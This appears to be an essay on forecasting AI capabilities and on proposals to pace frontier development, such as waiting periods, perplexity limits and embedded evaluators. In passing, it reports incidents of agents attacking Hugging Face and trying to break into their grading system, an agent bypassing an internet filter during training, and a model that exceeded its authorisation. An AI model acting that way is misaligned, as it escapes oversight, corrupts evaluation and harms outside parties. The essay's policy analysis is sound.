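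OpenAI also tried to predict GPT-4's abilities. Using models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, it forecast GPT-4's success rate on most of a set of short programming exercises, and the forecast was fairly accurate. But the GPT-4 Technical Report also describes a task on which extrapolation would have failed. In this task, the model has to judge whether someone was right to take a bet, given the odds, even if the bet turned out badly. Performance had been getting worse as models got larger, but GPT-4 did very well.

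Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) had collected many such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could predict it from the smaller models' results. In two- and three-digit arithmetic, for example, versions of GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of computing power, and then the score rose sharply at about 13 billion weights.

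*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns credit only if all ten are right. A model that gets each token right half the time, independently, will score 0.1 per cent. At 70 per cent per token it scores 3 per cent, at 90 per cent it scores 35 per cent, and at 99 per cent it scores 90 per cent. Accuracy per token improves steadily, while the score stays near zero and then rises sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92 per cent of the supposed emergent abilities in one large collection of tasks appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring methods. When they gave partial credit for arithmetic, the jumps largely disappeared.

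This helps forecasters, who may be able to see a steady trend underneath an apparent surprise. It is less comforting for anyone worried about dangerous abilities, because partial success often has no effect. An intruder who gets 49 of the 50 steps of a cyberattack right may achieve nothing. If a model succeeds at each step 98 per cent of the time, it will complete all 50 in 36 per cent of attempts, and at 99 per cent it will do so in 61 per cent. An error of one percentage point in forecasting the success rate per step therefore produces an error of about 25 points in forecasting how often the whole attack succeeds.

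Later work has narrowed the dispute but not settled it. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found that on some tasks models do no better than guessing until their pretraining loss falls below a certain value, even with smoother scoring, so the scoring does not explain every jump. If researchers knew the critical loss in advance, they could use a scaling law to estimate how large a run would reach it, but so far they have found such values by watching models cross them. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed published attempts to predict task performance and found that a simple trend fit well in only 39 per cent of cases, and that small changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely.

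A developer can often forecast the loss of a model it has not yet built, and sometimes the model's score on a familiar kind of test. It has much less basis for predicting when a particular new ability will appear, and both capability thresholds and research targets are about particular abilities.

### Inputs that developers can plan

Progress also depends on chips, electricity, staff and money. Developers arrange for these long before they need them, and outsiders can count many of them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a RAND report drafted mainly by language models under human direction. It lists computing power and capital investment among the few inputs to AI forecasting with real predictive value. Trends in computing power follow from the economics of hardware, and investors lose money if they are wrong. But the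 report also describes the field's methods as immature, with too few forecasts resolved so far to show who is well calibrated.

The world's AI computing capacity is doubling every seven months, according to a January 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At that rate, it would grow a hundredfold in a little under four years. A developer whose largest training run grew as fast could halve its avoidable loss in that time without any new ideas, provided it also found enough data. In a study that Google DeepMind commissioned, Epoch AI extended the trends in computing power, electricity and data to 2030 and judged that developers could probably overcome each bottleneck it examined.

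But steady progress of this kind needs exponentially growing inputs, and no budget can keep doubling indefinitely. If investors lost patience, every developer that depends on them would slow down at about the same time. A shared bottleneck like this undermines the averaging argument.

Staff are another input that a company can direct, although it cannot plan what they will discover. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that the number of weeks of documented work by its safety and alignment researchers had grown by 77 per cent between January and September, partly through new hires and partly because existing researchers had moved to this work.

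AI systems have become a research input, and a less steady one than buildings or staff. OpenAI estimates that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks its coding agents complete on their own rose from 23 to 46 per cent between March and October 2026. The median researcher's daily use of them in October would have cost $2,400 at the company's public prices, 62 per cent more than in September. The agents are best at work that was already easy to plan. They succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent at writing code for the systems that run finished models. If agents speed up routine engineering and leave the hard ideas to people, progress will depend more on those ideas and may become less regular. If agents start having the ideas as well, past rates of progress will not reliably predict future ones.

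### The Epoch Capabilities Index since 2024

Whether abilities have improved steadily depends on how one measures them. A single benchmark eventually stops distinguishing between the best models, because they all get nearly everything right. Epoch AI therefore combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses item response theory, a statistical method that exam boards use to compare students who took different exams. The method gives each model an ability, and each benchmark a difficulty and a steepness, which is how sharply scores rise as ability passes that difficulty. It chooses the values that best reproduce the known scores. According to the summary page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, not every model has to take every test, so researchers can link old benchmarks to new ones through the models that took both.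 Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Another Epoch AI analysis found that scores on different benchmarks correlate well even across subjects, which gives some justification for using a single number.

In September 2024 OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI finds that the best score has since risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year. Of the thirteen models that set a record between September 2024 and June 2026, GPT-5 Pro was the furthest from the line, falling short by about 2.2 points, or roughly eight weeks of progress. No record in this period lasted much longer than three months, whereas GPT-4 had led for about a year after March 2023, according to Epoch AI.

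A trend line tends to fit the data it was drawn from, so later models are a better test. Extended to early September 2026, this line reaches 165.3. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives a score of 166 for Astra, which OpenAI released that month. The record had not moved all summer, and in August this could have looked like the start of a plateau. By late October, Claude Opus 5.5 had tied Astra for first place, and Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 were at 166, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Lee had given Fable 5.1 a score of 164 a few weeks earlier, but Epoch AI recalculates the scores as new results come in, so a difference of a point or two means little.

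Some of this steadiness comes from the way companies release models. A developer can hold back an improvement until its next release or spread one discovery over several. Developers also respond to each other. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days in November 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). OpenAI set ten of the thirteen records, so they don't come from many independent teams whose luck might average out. A straight line on this scale also need not mean equal gains in usefulness, because the method does not determine how useful a point is to anyone. A different scale could turn the same history into a curve.

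A predictable average can also hide large differences between abilities. Lee calculated separate scores for mathematics, where Astra set a record of 170, and for software engineering, where its 164 was below Fable 5.1's 167. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard the organisation expects of an employee. Even a perfect forecast of those scores would not have predicted this result. The measurements may also get worse. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reports that abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

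### Rare ideas behind a smooth line

A sceptic can accept these figures but object that the line stayed straight only because somebody had a new idea in time. Training models to reason may have been such an idea. Models without that training improved by only 6 points a year on the ECI, and their trend line, extended to September 2026, reaches about 145. A forecast based on that line would have been about 21 points too low, which is a year and a half of progress at the later rate.

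Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined the change more closely by fitting eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability, using only data up to a certain date, and checking how well each curve predicted later results. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, fitted best on three of the measures (the ECI, a mathematics index and METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete). Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. On the fourth measure, an index of unusual machine-learning problems, a single straight line fitted best. Epoch AI suggests this may be because the test gives models few attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not been training for, but also says that it has little early data.

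The report does not show that one idea caused the change. Over the same few months, developers also began using more reinforcement learning and giving models more computing power to answer each question. The three measures that sped up mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, so other abilities may have sped up less. The date of the change is also uncertain. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI put it in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model came out, and estimated that the rate rose from about 8 to 15 points a year.

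Defenders of the aggregate view can reasonably reply that once an idea works, developers spend years enlarging and refining it, and they can plan this work. Nearly two years of steady gains followed the arrival of reasoning models. When gains from one method begin to flatten, money and researchers move to whatever looks most promising, which makes someone more likely to find a replacement. Chipmakers kept Moore's law going for decades this way, through a succession of different techniques.

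But the record since GPT-4 is too short to show how reliably replacements appear. It contains one clear change of pace in about three and a half years. If such changes arrive at random, a single example is statistically compatible with average rates ranging from one every eight months or so to less than one a century. The next change could also be a slowdown, since the current method may stop producing gains before anyone finds a better one.

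Epoch AI forecasts a best score of about 170 for 1 January 2027, with a 90 per cent chance that the next record-setting model would score between 166 and 176. The range allows for error in the slope of the trend line and for the usual scatter of models around it, but not for a change in the trend itself, like the one in 2024.

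## The case that progress can be paced without being predicted

People who want to pace AI progress think they can act without knowing whether Epoch AI's trend line will hold or when the next breakthrough will come. Like the monitoring board in a drug trial, a developer or government needs a measurement (here, of the model or its safeguards), a rule about which results require stopping, and the power to enforce that rule on the next training run or release.

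Some rules of this kind stop a developer from proceeding until it meets a condition, such as passing a test of its safeguards, which may take years. Others impose a fixed wait. In 2026 the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI proposed both types of rule, and both companies held back some of their own work.

### From general calls to a plan

In June 2026, Altman and Pachocki called for an international body able to slow AI development. They wrote in OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* that powerful systems must remain under human control. OpenAI's *Our principles* anticipates periods when the company will have to solve serious safety problems with governments and other developers "before proceeding further with our work". To act on this principle, someone must be able to tell when such a period has begun. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, also from June, more specifically proposes giving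 government the power to block the deployment of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm.

In July, employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Early in September, Pachocki wrote that he feared no one was prepared for machine intelligence to keep rising rapidly, MyJoyOnline reported. He thought developers could not manage the risks alone and asked for common safety standards and more cooperation with governments, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI scientist warns AI could outpace human control*.

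A few days later Amodei took up the employees' phrase in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. The second was an incident in July. During a test of their hacking skills, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and tried to break into the system grading them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers.

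That is a bold forecast, and Amodei uses it to argue that developers should start slowing down now. If he is wrong about the timing, the case for starting immediately is weaker, but a gate would work the same way.

Amodei thinks the 2023 proposals to slow down made little sense then because nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. That year's models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, so researchers could not have learned much from them about those dangers. Today's models give researchers plenty to study, and he believes an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong.

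Popper and Polanyi would have objected that better alignment may need a breakthrough. Extra time makes a discovery more likely, but nobody can know that a year or two will be enough.

Amodei set out three steps. First, each frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, lasting access similar to an employee's, to check whether the company follows its safety practices and to report incidents. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The second needs governments because some coordination is legally difficult. For example, competition law generally restricts agreements between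 rivals to hold back their products.

Pacing, as Amodei describes it, means that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models and that outsiders confirm they have done so. He stressed that it does not mean halting training or technical progress.

### Five principles for a law

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed five principles for American legislation, which would apply to companies whose models are at or near the frontier. The fullest accounts of the principles are in Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) and, for the first two, in Hot Air's hostile opinion piece *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026).

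| Principle | What somebody measures | Who decides | What can stop | What continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | The risks of a new frontier model, before training and internal use as well as before release | The developer writes the assessment, and shares sensitive parts with evaluators or regulators | Nothing directly | All work, once the assessment exists |
| Testing and auditing | Dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and loss of control | The government, using its own tests or those of outsiders it licenses | Training, internal use or release of a model with unacceptable risks | Work on models that pass |
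| Embedded evaluators | Whether the company does what its safety policies require | Evaluators check and report | Nothing directly | All work |
| Waiting period | Whether a new model is much more capable than earlier ones | The law sets about 60 to 90 days, which an agency can extend | Use of the new model to improve its successors | Other uses of the model |
| Safeguards that match capability | A model's abilities, compared with its safety and security | The government | Training or deployment of a model with inadequate safeguards | Work on models with adequate ones |

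In June, Anthropic asked for government power over deployment. By November, Amodei wanted that power to cover training and internal use too. This matters because a rule about releases alone would not cover a model that a developer uses internally for months to help build the next one.

The waiting period is 60 days for every model, while the second and fifth principles depend on test results. Tests can miss a danger, especially if the model detects that it is being tested. But waiting doesn't ensure that anyone finds or fixes a problem in that time.

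Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, supports much of the plan but doubts that it would bind anyone who wanted to evade it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argues that a company could meet a requirement for risk reports without taking them seriously. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety document to satisfy a California law and keeps a separate policy for its real decisions. The leading developers already test their models before release, so requiring tests would change little unless a bad result had consequences. He adds that embedded evaluators have not received the full employee-like access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised, because the companies want to protect their trade secrets.

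Amodei would address part of this problem by letting a regulator block a model, but the regulator can use that power well only if it has good information. Evaluators' access is therefore probably the most important detail to get right. Without it, officials would have to rely on the company's own account of its models, which commercial pressure gives the company reasons to make reassuring.

Amodei describes stopping or pausing AI development altogether as "both infeasible and undesirable". He writes that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and that the technology could bring large benefits, which he believes companies can deliver safely. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would want a pause if every country joined it, since only the first reason depends on whether other countries stop. Others think pacing is far too weak. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, and Senator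 Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

### What a waiting period does to the pace

Amodei's fourth principle is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he compares the wait before a new model helps design its successor to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. A control rod keeps a chain reaction from running away by absorbing some of the neutrons that would otherwise split more atoms. The wait likewise interrupts the loop of self-improvement and gives human researchers time to study the new model.

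Anthropic plans to try a shorter version itself. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research meant to make later models more capable. It may still use the model for safety and security research once it has confirmed that internal use is safe.

How much a wait slows the pace depends on how long a generation of models takes. If a developer can do no work on the next generation until the wait is over, the wait lies wholly on the critical path, the chain of steps that determines when a project finishes. When a generation takes *T* days and the wait is *w* days, the number of generations per year falls by the fraction *w*/(*T* + *w*). For a developer that needs 120 days per generation, that fraction is *w*/(120 + *w*).

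| Wait | Days per generation | Generations per year | Reduction | Most generations possible per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 3.0 | None | No limit |
| 14 days | 134 | 2.7 | 10% | 26 |
| 60 days | 180 | 2.0 | 33% | 6 |
| 90 days | 210 | 1.7 | 43% | 4 |

The last column gives the result if AI systems did all the remaining work instantly. A developer with a 60-day wait could still produce only about six generations a year. The same wait would cut the number of generations by one third if the work took 120 days, and by two thirds if it took 30. The wait therefore slows development by a larger proportion as research speeds up, whether or not anyone predicted the speed-up. Anthropic's 14 days would be a very loose limit, allowing 26 generations a year.

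The real effect would probably be smaller than the table shows, because a developer can still use its older models to help prepare data, build data centres and test ideas during the wait. Suppose the new model makes research 20 per cent faster than the old one. In 60 days with the old model, the team does what would have taken 50 days with the new one. The wait would then delay each generation by ten days rather than 60, and reduce the number of generations by about 8 per cent. If the new model doubled the speed of research, the delay would be 30 days and the reduction would be 20 per cent.

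Developers would also spend part of the wait on safety tests they would have run anyway. Some might avoid the wait entirely by training a series of models that each fall just short of counting as much more capable. Others might build fewer generations with larger jumps between them, which could be more dangerous than steady steps. Lawmakers will therefore have to define a substantial gain in capability carefully and make small gains count cumulatively.

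### Anthropic's six weeks

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic's existing models remain available. According to Freedom Bunker, a partisan site, Anthropic is separately holding general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at spotting misuse.

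Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work in recent months and is now moving more than 100 others, mainly from the teams that advance its models' capabilities. It has begun to restrict its most sensitive training to computers that few people can access, and is revising its training data and reinforcement-learning exercises, as Mynavi News reports. Amodei calls most of the company's steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

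The six-week delay will set the next model back by less than six weeks of progress, because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues. The history of the transformer shows that researchers can find an important idea using very few chips. If a developer postpones a large run while its researchers keep experimenting, it may start the run with a better recipe and recover part of the lost time. Transferring more than 100 people could slow the company more than the delay does, because they would otherwise have been looking for such improvements.

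Outsiders also can't easily check what the delay achieved. Anthropic will judge for itself in January whether its safeguards have improved enough, and says it will wait longer if they have not. A company whose run was late for an ordinary reason, such as a chip shortage, could describe the delay as caution. There is no evidence that Anthropic did this, but only someone inside the company could rule it out. Embedded evaluators could check if they had access to the plans for the run.

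### A limit based on perplexity

On 22 November, Pachocki proposed a different kind of gate. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which rises and falls with loss.

To calculate perplexity, a tester takes text the model did not see in training and records the probability the model gave to each token that came next. Suppose these probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 for three tokens. Their natural logarithms, with the minus signs removed, are about 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, which average 1.39. This average is the log-perplexity, or loss. Raising *e* to that power gives a perplexity of 4, equivalent to a choice among four equally likely options.

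OpenAI tested its models on internal code and measured a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and about 0.91 for GPT-4, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). Assuming natural logarithms, these are perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.5. They are much lower than Chinchilla's 6.9 partly because code is more predictable than ordinary prose. Once log-perplexity fell below 0.8, OpenAI saw what Pachocki called transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. A model at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematical problems that the company had been giving its models for over a year.

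Pachocki expects more such abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. But he does not know what they will be, and OpenAI may not be testing for them, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports. He also thinks automated research could produce a rapid series of advances in pretraining "as soon as 2027", because researchers have often overlooked simple ideas for years.

He proposes a limit that developers would promise not to cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One milestone he suggests is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Once developers reached that milestone, they could move to a second limit with its own milestone. In the meantime, they could continue any research that did not take a model past the current limit.

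Developers can forecast a model's loss much better than its abilities, and this proposal makes good use of that. A threshold defined by a dangerous ability may be triggered only after a model has the ability. The proposal defines the threshold by loss instead, so developers can cancel a training run before it starts, even if no one knows what the model would have been able to do.

Perplexity is a poor measure of ability in other respects, and Pachocki himself listed four weaknesses, according to Mint's *Explained*. Different developers train and test on different data, so their figures are hard to compare. A given perplexity does not correspond to success at any particular task. Nobody knows how low a perfect model's perplexity would be. Reasoning at length before answering makes a model much more capable without changing its perplexity.

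The last of these objections is the most serious. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz objects that perplexity barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, even though reasoning models greatly changed what AI systems could do during that period. A developer at the limit could keep its loss constant, move its staff and chips to reinforcement learning, and produce a far more dangerous model without breaking the rule.

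According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out that a low perplexity score does not prove that a model is accurate, and Microsoft's AI chief said that different companies' scores are not directly comparable. But Mowshowitz quotes someone at METR who considers perplexity a much better guide for pacing than computing power. Researchers keep finding ways to get more out of each chip, so a cap on computing power would gradually allow more capable models. A limit on perplexity would not loosen this way, because it applies to the result of pretraining however the developer achieved it.

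Pachocki's post calls for limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and the other measurements would have to cover what happens after pretraining. He has not yet suggested a number or a date for the first limit. No other developer had publicly agreed to such a limit when he published the proposal.

If developers do agree, they may face a long wait. A successor to chain-of-thought monitors may require a breakthrough, so nobody can say whether it will take six months or ten years. Under a strict rule, progress past the limit would stop until the successor existed. This is an advantage if the danger is real, because no one would pass the limit without the safeguard. But the longer the wait, the more reason developers have to abandon the agreement or accept a weak monitor as good enough. They can make both harder to do by defining the milestone precisely and having outsiders judge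 it before anyone reaches the limit.

On 30 November, the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made Pachocki's idea company policy. They proposed evolving limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, and requiring developers to show they have sufficient safeguards before each new threshold. The first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Altman and Brockman described perplexity as the company's closest approximation to a model's IQ and would use it alongside other tests.

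OpenAI and Anthropic differ over who would decide whether development can proceed. Altman and Brockman emphasise standards that developers share, whereas Amodei wants a law that lets officials stop a training run. Companies could probably adopt shared standards sooner than legislators could pass a law, but a company could also abandon those standards more quickly.

### Training runs that OpenAI stopped

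OpenAI had already shown that a developer can stop large runs at short notice. After the attack on Hugging Face, it paused reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for deployment. The pause lasted two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company also kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

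OpenAI stopped work again in September. On the 20th, an agent in a training run got around a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and all use of them with tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident in its additional safeguards, but set no date.

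At the end of September, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

The August holds ended within weeks. The end of the September pause is harder to date. Overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that by 18 November OpenAI had listed a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models. OpenAI could hardly have prepared that release without testing its most capable models again, so at least part of the pause had presumably ended by then. The company appears to have replaced GPT-6.1 Astra with the later model instead of releasing it late.

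These events are strong evidence that a company can control progress without being able to forecast it. OpenAI stopped the runs without knowing what they would have produced. But it acted only after its agents had misbehaved, and each time it decided alone when to restart. A pause of a few weeks also does not show that a company could pause for a year. Altman and Brockman said that the September pause put OpenAI at a competitive disadvantage, and gave this as a reason for common standards that would let developers be careful without falling behind, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

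### Rivals and China

If one developer slows down and the others don't, it may lose the lead to one of them, and the frontier will advance almost as fast as before. Freedom Bunker reported that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was delaying its next run. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

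Amodei hopes that other companies will copy Anthropic's example. He has seen something similar in recruitment, where rivals took more interest in a safety practice after candidates gave it as a reason for choosing Anthropic. OpenAI did match his commitment to embedded evaluators. However, giving evaluators access is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than slowing its research, so this is only weak evidence that rivals would also copy a delay. They would probably need a law or a binding agreement to do that.

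A US law would not bind developers in China. President Trump has argued for lighter rules by citing the risk that China will catch up, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Amodei's answer is to slow China as well, since a larger American lead would leave more room for caution. He wants the United States to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment, cut off remote access from China to data centres, protect model weights and research secrets from theft, and take stronger measures against distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of someone else's.

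The room for pacing depends on how much it slows American developers. Amodei says their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to twelve months. Suppose that a 60-day wait cut American progress by the full third in the table, and that Chinese developers advanced as fast as the Americans had before. The Americans would lose four months of their lead every year, and a lead of six to twelve months would be gone in one and a half to three years. If the wait cut American progress by only 8 per cent, as in the example of a model that speeds up research by a fifth, the lead would last more than six years.

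Both calculations assume that Chinese progress doesn't depend on American progress. If Chinese developers learn partly by copying American models, they would slow down when the Americans did. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei allows, and doubts that China would push the frontier much further once it had caught up. Even so, the objection is serious for a gate that might stay shut for years, as Pachocki's might, though much weaker against a delay of a few weeks.

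### Who would control the gate

Many critics of Amodei's plan accept that progress can be slowed but distrust the people who would do it. Dave Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But his *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company has an interest in rules that preserve the current order. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself at all.

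Amodei agrees with him on that point, at least in part. In his second essay, he wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have complied with every rule.

Hot Air makes the harsher accusation that the outside auditors would come from organisations with financial or personal ties to Anthropic and its founders. These ties don't prove the scheme the article alleges, but any system of licensed testers has a conflict of interest if companies choose or fund their own testers. Public funding would reduce that conflict, as would having the government assign the testers.

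Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could shut it down. He also expects large developers, which can afford many lawyers, to write rules that keep newcomers out, Freedom Bunker reports.

The risk of capture differs by instrument. Risk assessments and audits cost about the same for companies of any size, so they burden small challengers more, although Amodei would exempt companies far from the frontier. A waiting period burdens the leader most if it applies only to models that advance the frontier, as in Anthropic's own trial. Companies a few months behind could still use their new models immediately, and would catch up a little with each generation. A common limit on perplexity would also let followers catch up, but not overtake the leader. People who worry about capture therefore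 have more reason to object to licences and audits than to a waiting period.

### Preparing to pace

The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, argues that a government can also prepare to pace AI without yet slowing anything. The AI Futures Project, which writes forecasts and scenarios about AI, believes that the American government could already require companies to pace frontier development with little preparation, but that preparation would make pacing more effective and less costly.

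If nobody can predict when a dangerous ability will arrive, a government that waits for clear evidence may have very little time to act. It would have to define which models count, find qualified testers, locate the largest groups of chips and give some agency the legal power to intervene, which could take many months. Doing this work early is therefore more valuable when progress is harder to predict. If the danger never comes, relatively little would be wasted, and the preparation does not require companies to give up any training runs.

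Preparation also addresses a reasonable worry about acting too soon. If an agency designs a gate in a hurry, it may rely on a bad measurement, and companies would then spend years adapting to the wrong rule. Trial runs, such as Anthropic's 14-day wait, could reveal how easily a developer can work around a rule before Congress makes it compulsory. The danger is that officials keep improving the gate and never close it. They could guard against this by deciding in advance which test results would make them close it.

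A reader of the AI Futures Project replied that no existing law lets the government impose such limits, and that passing one would take longer than the project's timelines allow. If so, the legal authority is the most urgent thing to prepare. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and that their leaders have joined calls for an AI bill. But the White House may be unreceptive, since Trump has dismissed calls for regulation.

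## How forecasts of AI progress have fared

Investors, officials and safety researchers plan around forecasts of AI progress, although a government can hold back a training run without one. Many of these forecasts can now be checked against what happened. If progress is predictable in aggregate, predictions about broad measures should be close, but if nobody can forecast the rate of progress, they should miss as badly as predictions about single discoveries.

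### Scores that came early, effects that came late

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid forecasters on the Hypermind prediction platform to predict the best scores AI systems would reach on four benchmarks over the next four years. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022, whose participants included AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records on earlier questions. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, gave figures for each stage of a rapid takeoff. Metaculus, a forecasting website, combines forecasts from anyone who wants to take part.

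| Who made the forecast, and when | What they expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hypermind's forecasters, August 2021 | 13% on MATH, a set of school competition problems, by June 2022 | 50% |
| Hypermind's forecasters, August 2021 | 57% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, by June 2022 | 68% |
| Hypermind's forecasters, August 2021 | 70% on recognising deliberately altered images, by June 2022 | 67% |
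| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025 |
| AI experts, 2022 | 8.6% chance of the same | The same |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, by mid-2025 | About 75% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, 2016 | Deep learning would outdo radiologists within five years, so hospitals should stop training them | Hospitals still train and hire radiologists |
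| Programmers in a METR trial, early 2025 | AI tools would cut their working time by 24% | They took 19% longer |
| Metaculus users, spring 2023 | A "weakly general" AI in about 2026 | By mid-2026 they expected it in about 2028 |

Hypermind's forecasters had not expected a score of 50 per cent on MATH until 2025. Google reached it in 2022 with Minerva, a model trained on scientific text, by having it write out its working and taking the most common of many answers. None of these ideas mattered as much as the transformer, but together they produced three years of expected progress in one year. Steinhardt reviewed the next round in 2023 and found that the Metaculus crowd had done well on the same two exams, while Hypermind's forecasters and the superforecasters had again guessed too low. In the institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 per cent to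 what happened on four AI questions. The AI experts did better, at 24.6 per cent, but they too expected slower progress.

People have more often overestimated how quickly AI would affect work. Hinton was right that software would become good at reading scans, but radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors, decide which scans to do and take responsibility for mistakes. METR's trial is better evidence because it randomly allowed or barred AI tools on each of 246 tasks done by 16 experienced open-source programmers. Even afterwards, the programmers wrongly thought the tools had made them about 20 per cent faster. METR (2026) later reported that newer models seemed to speed programmers up, but that its method had become unreliable, partly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. The programmers in the trial may therefore have been wrong more about when AI would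 speed them up than about whether it would.

Benchmarks have clear questions and usually automatic marking, so developers can train models to do well on similar tasks. An employer has to explain what she wants, check the result and decide who is responsible for it. Forecasters who treat benchmark scores as a measure of useful work will therefore tend to expect practical effects too early, even if they predict the scores correctly.

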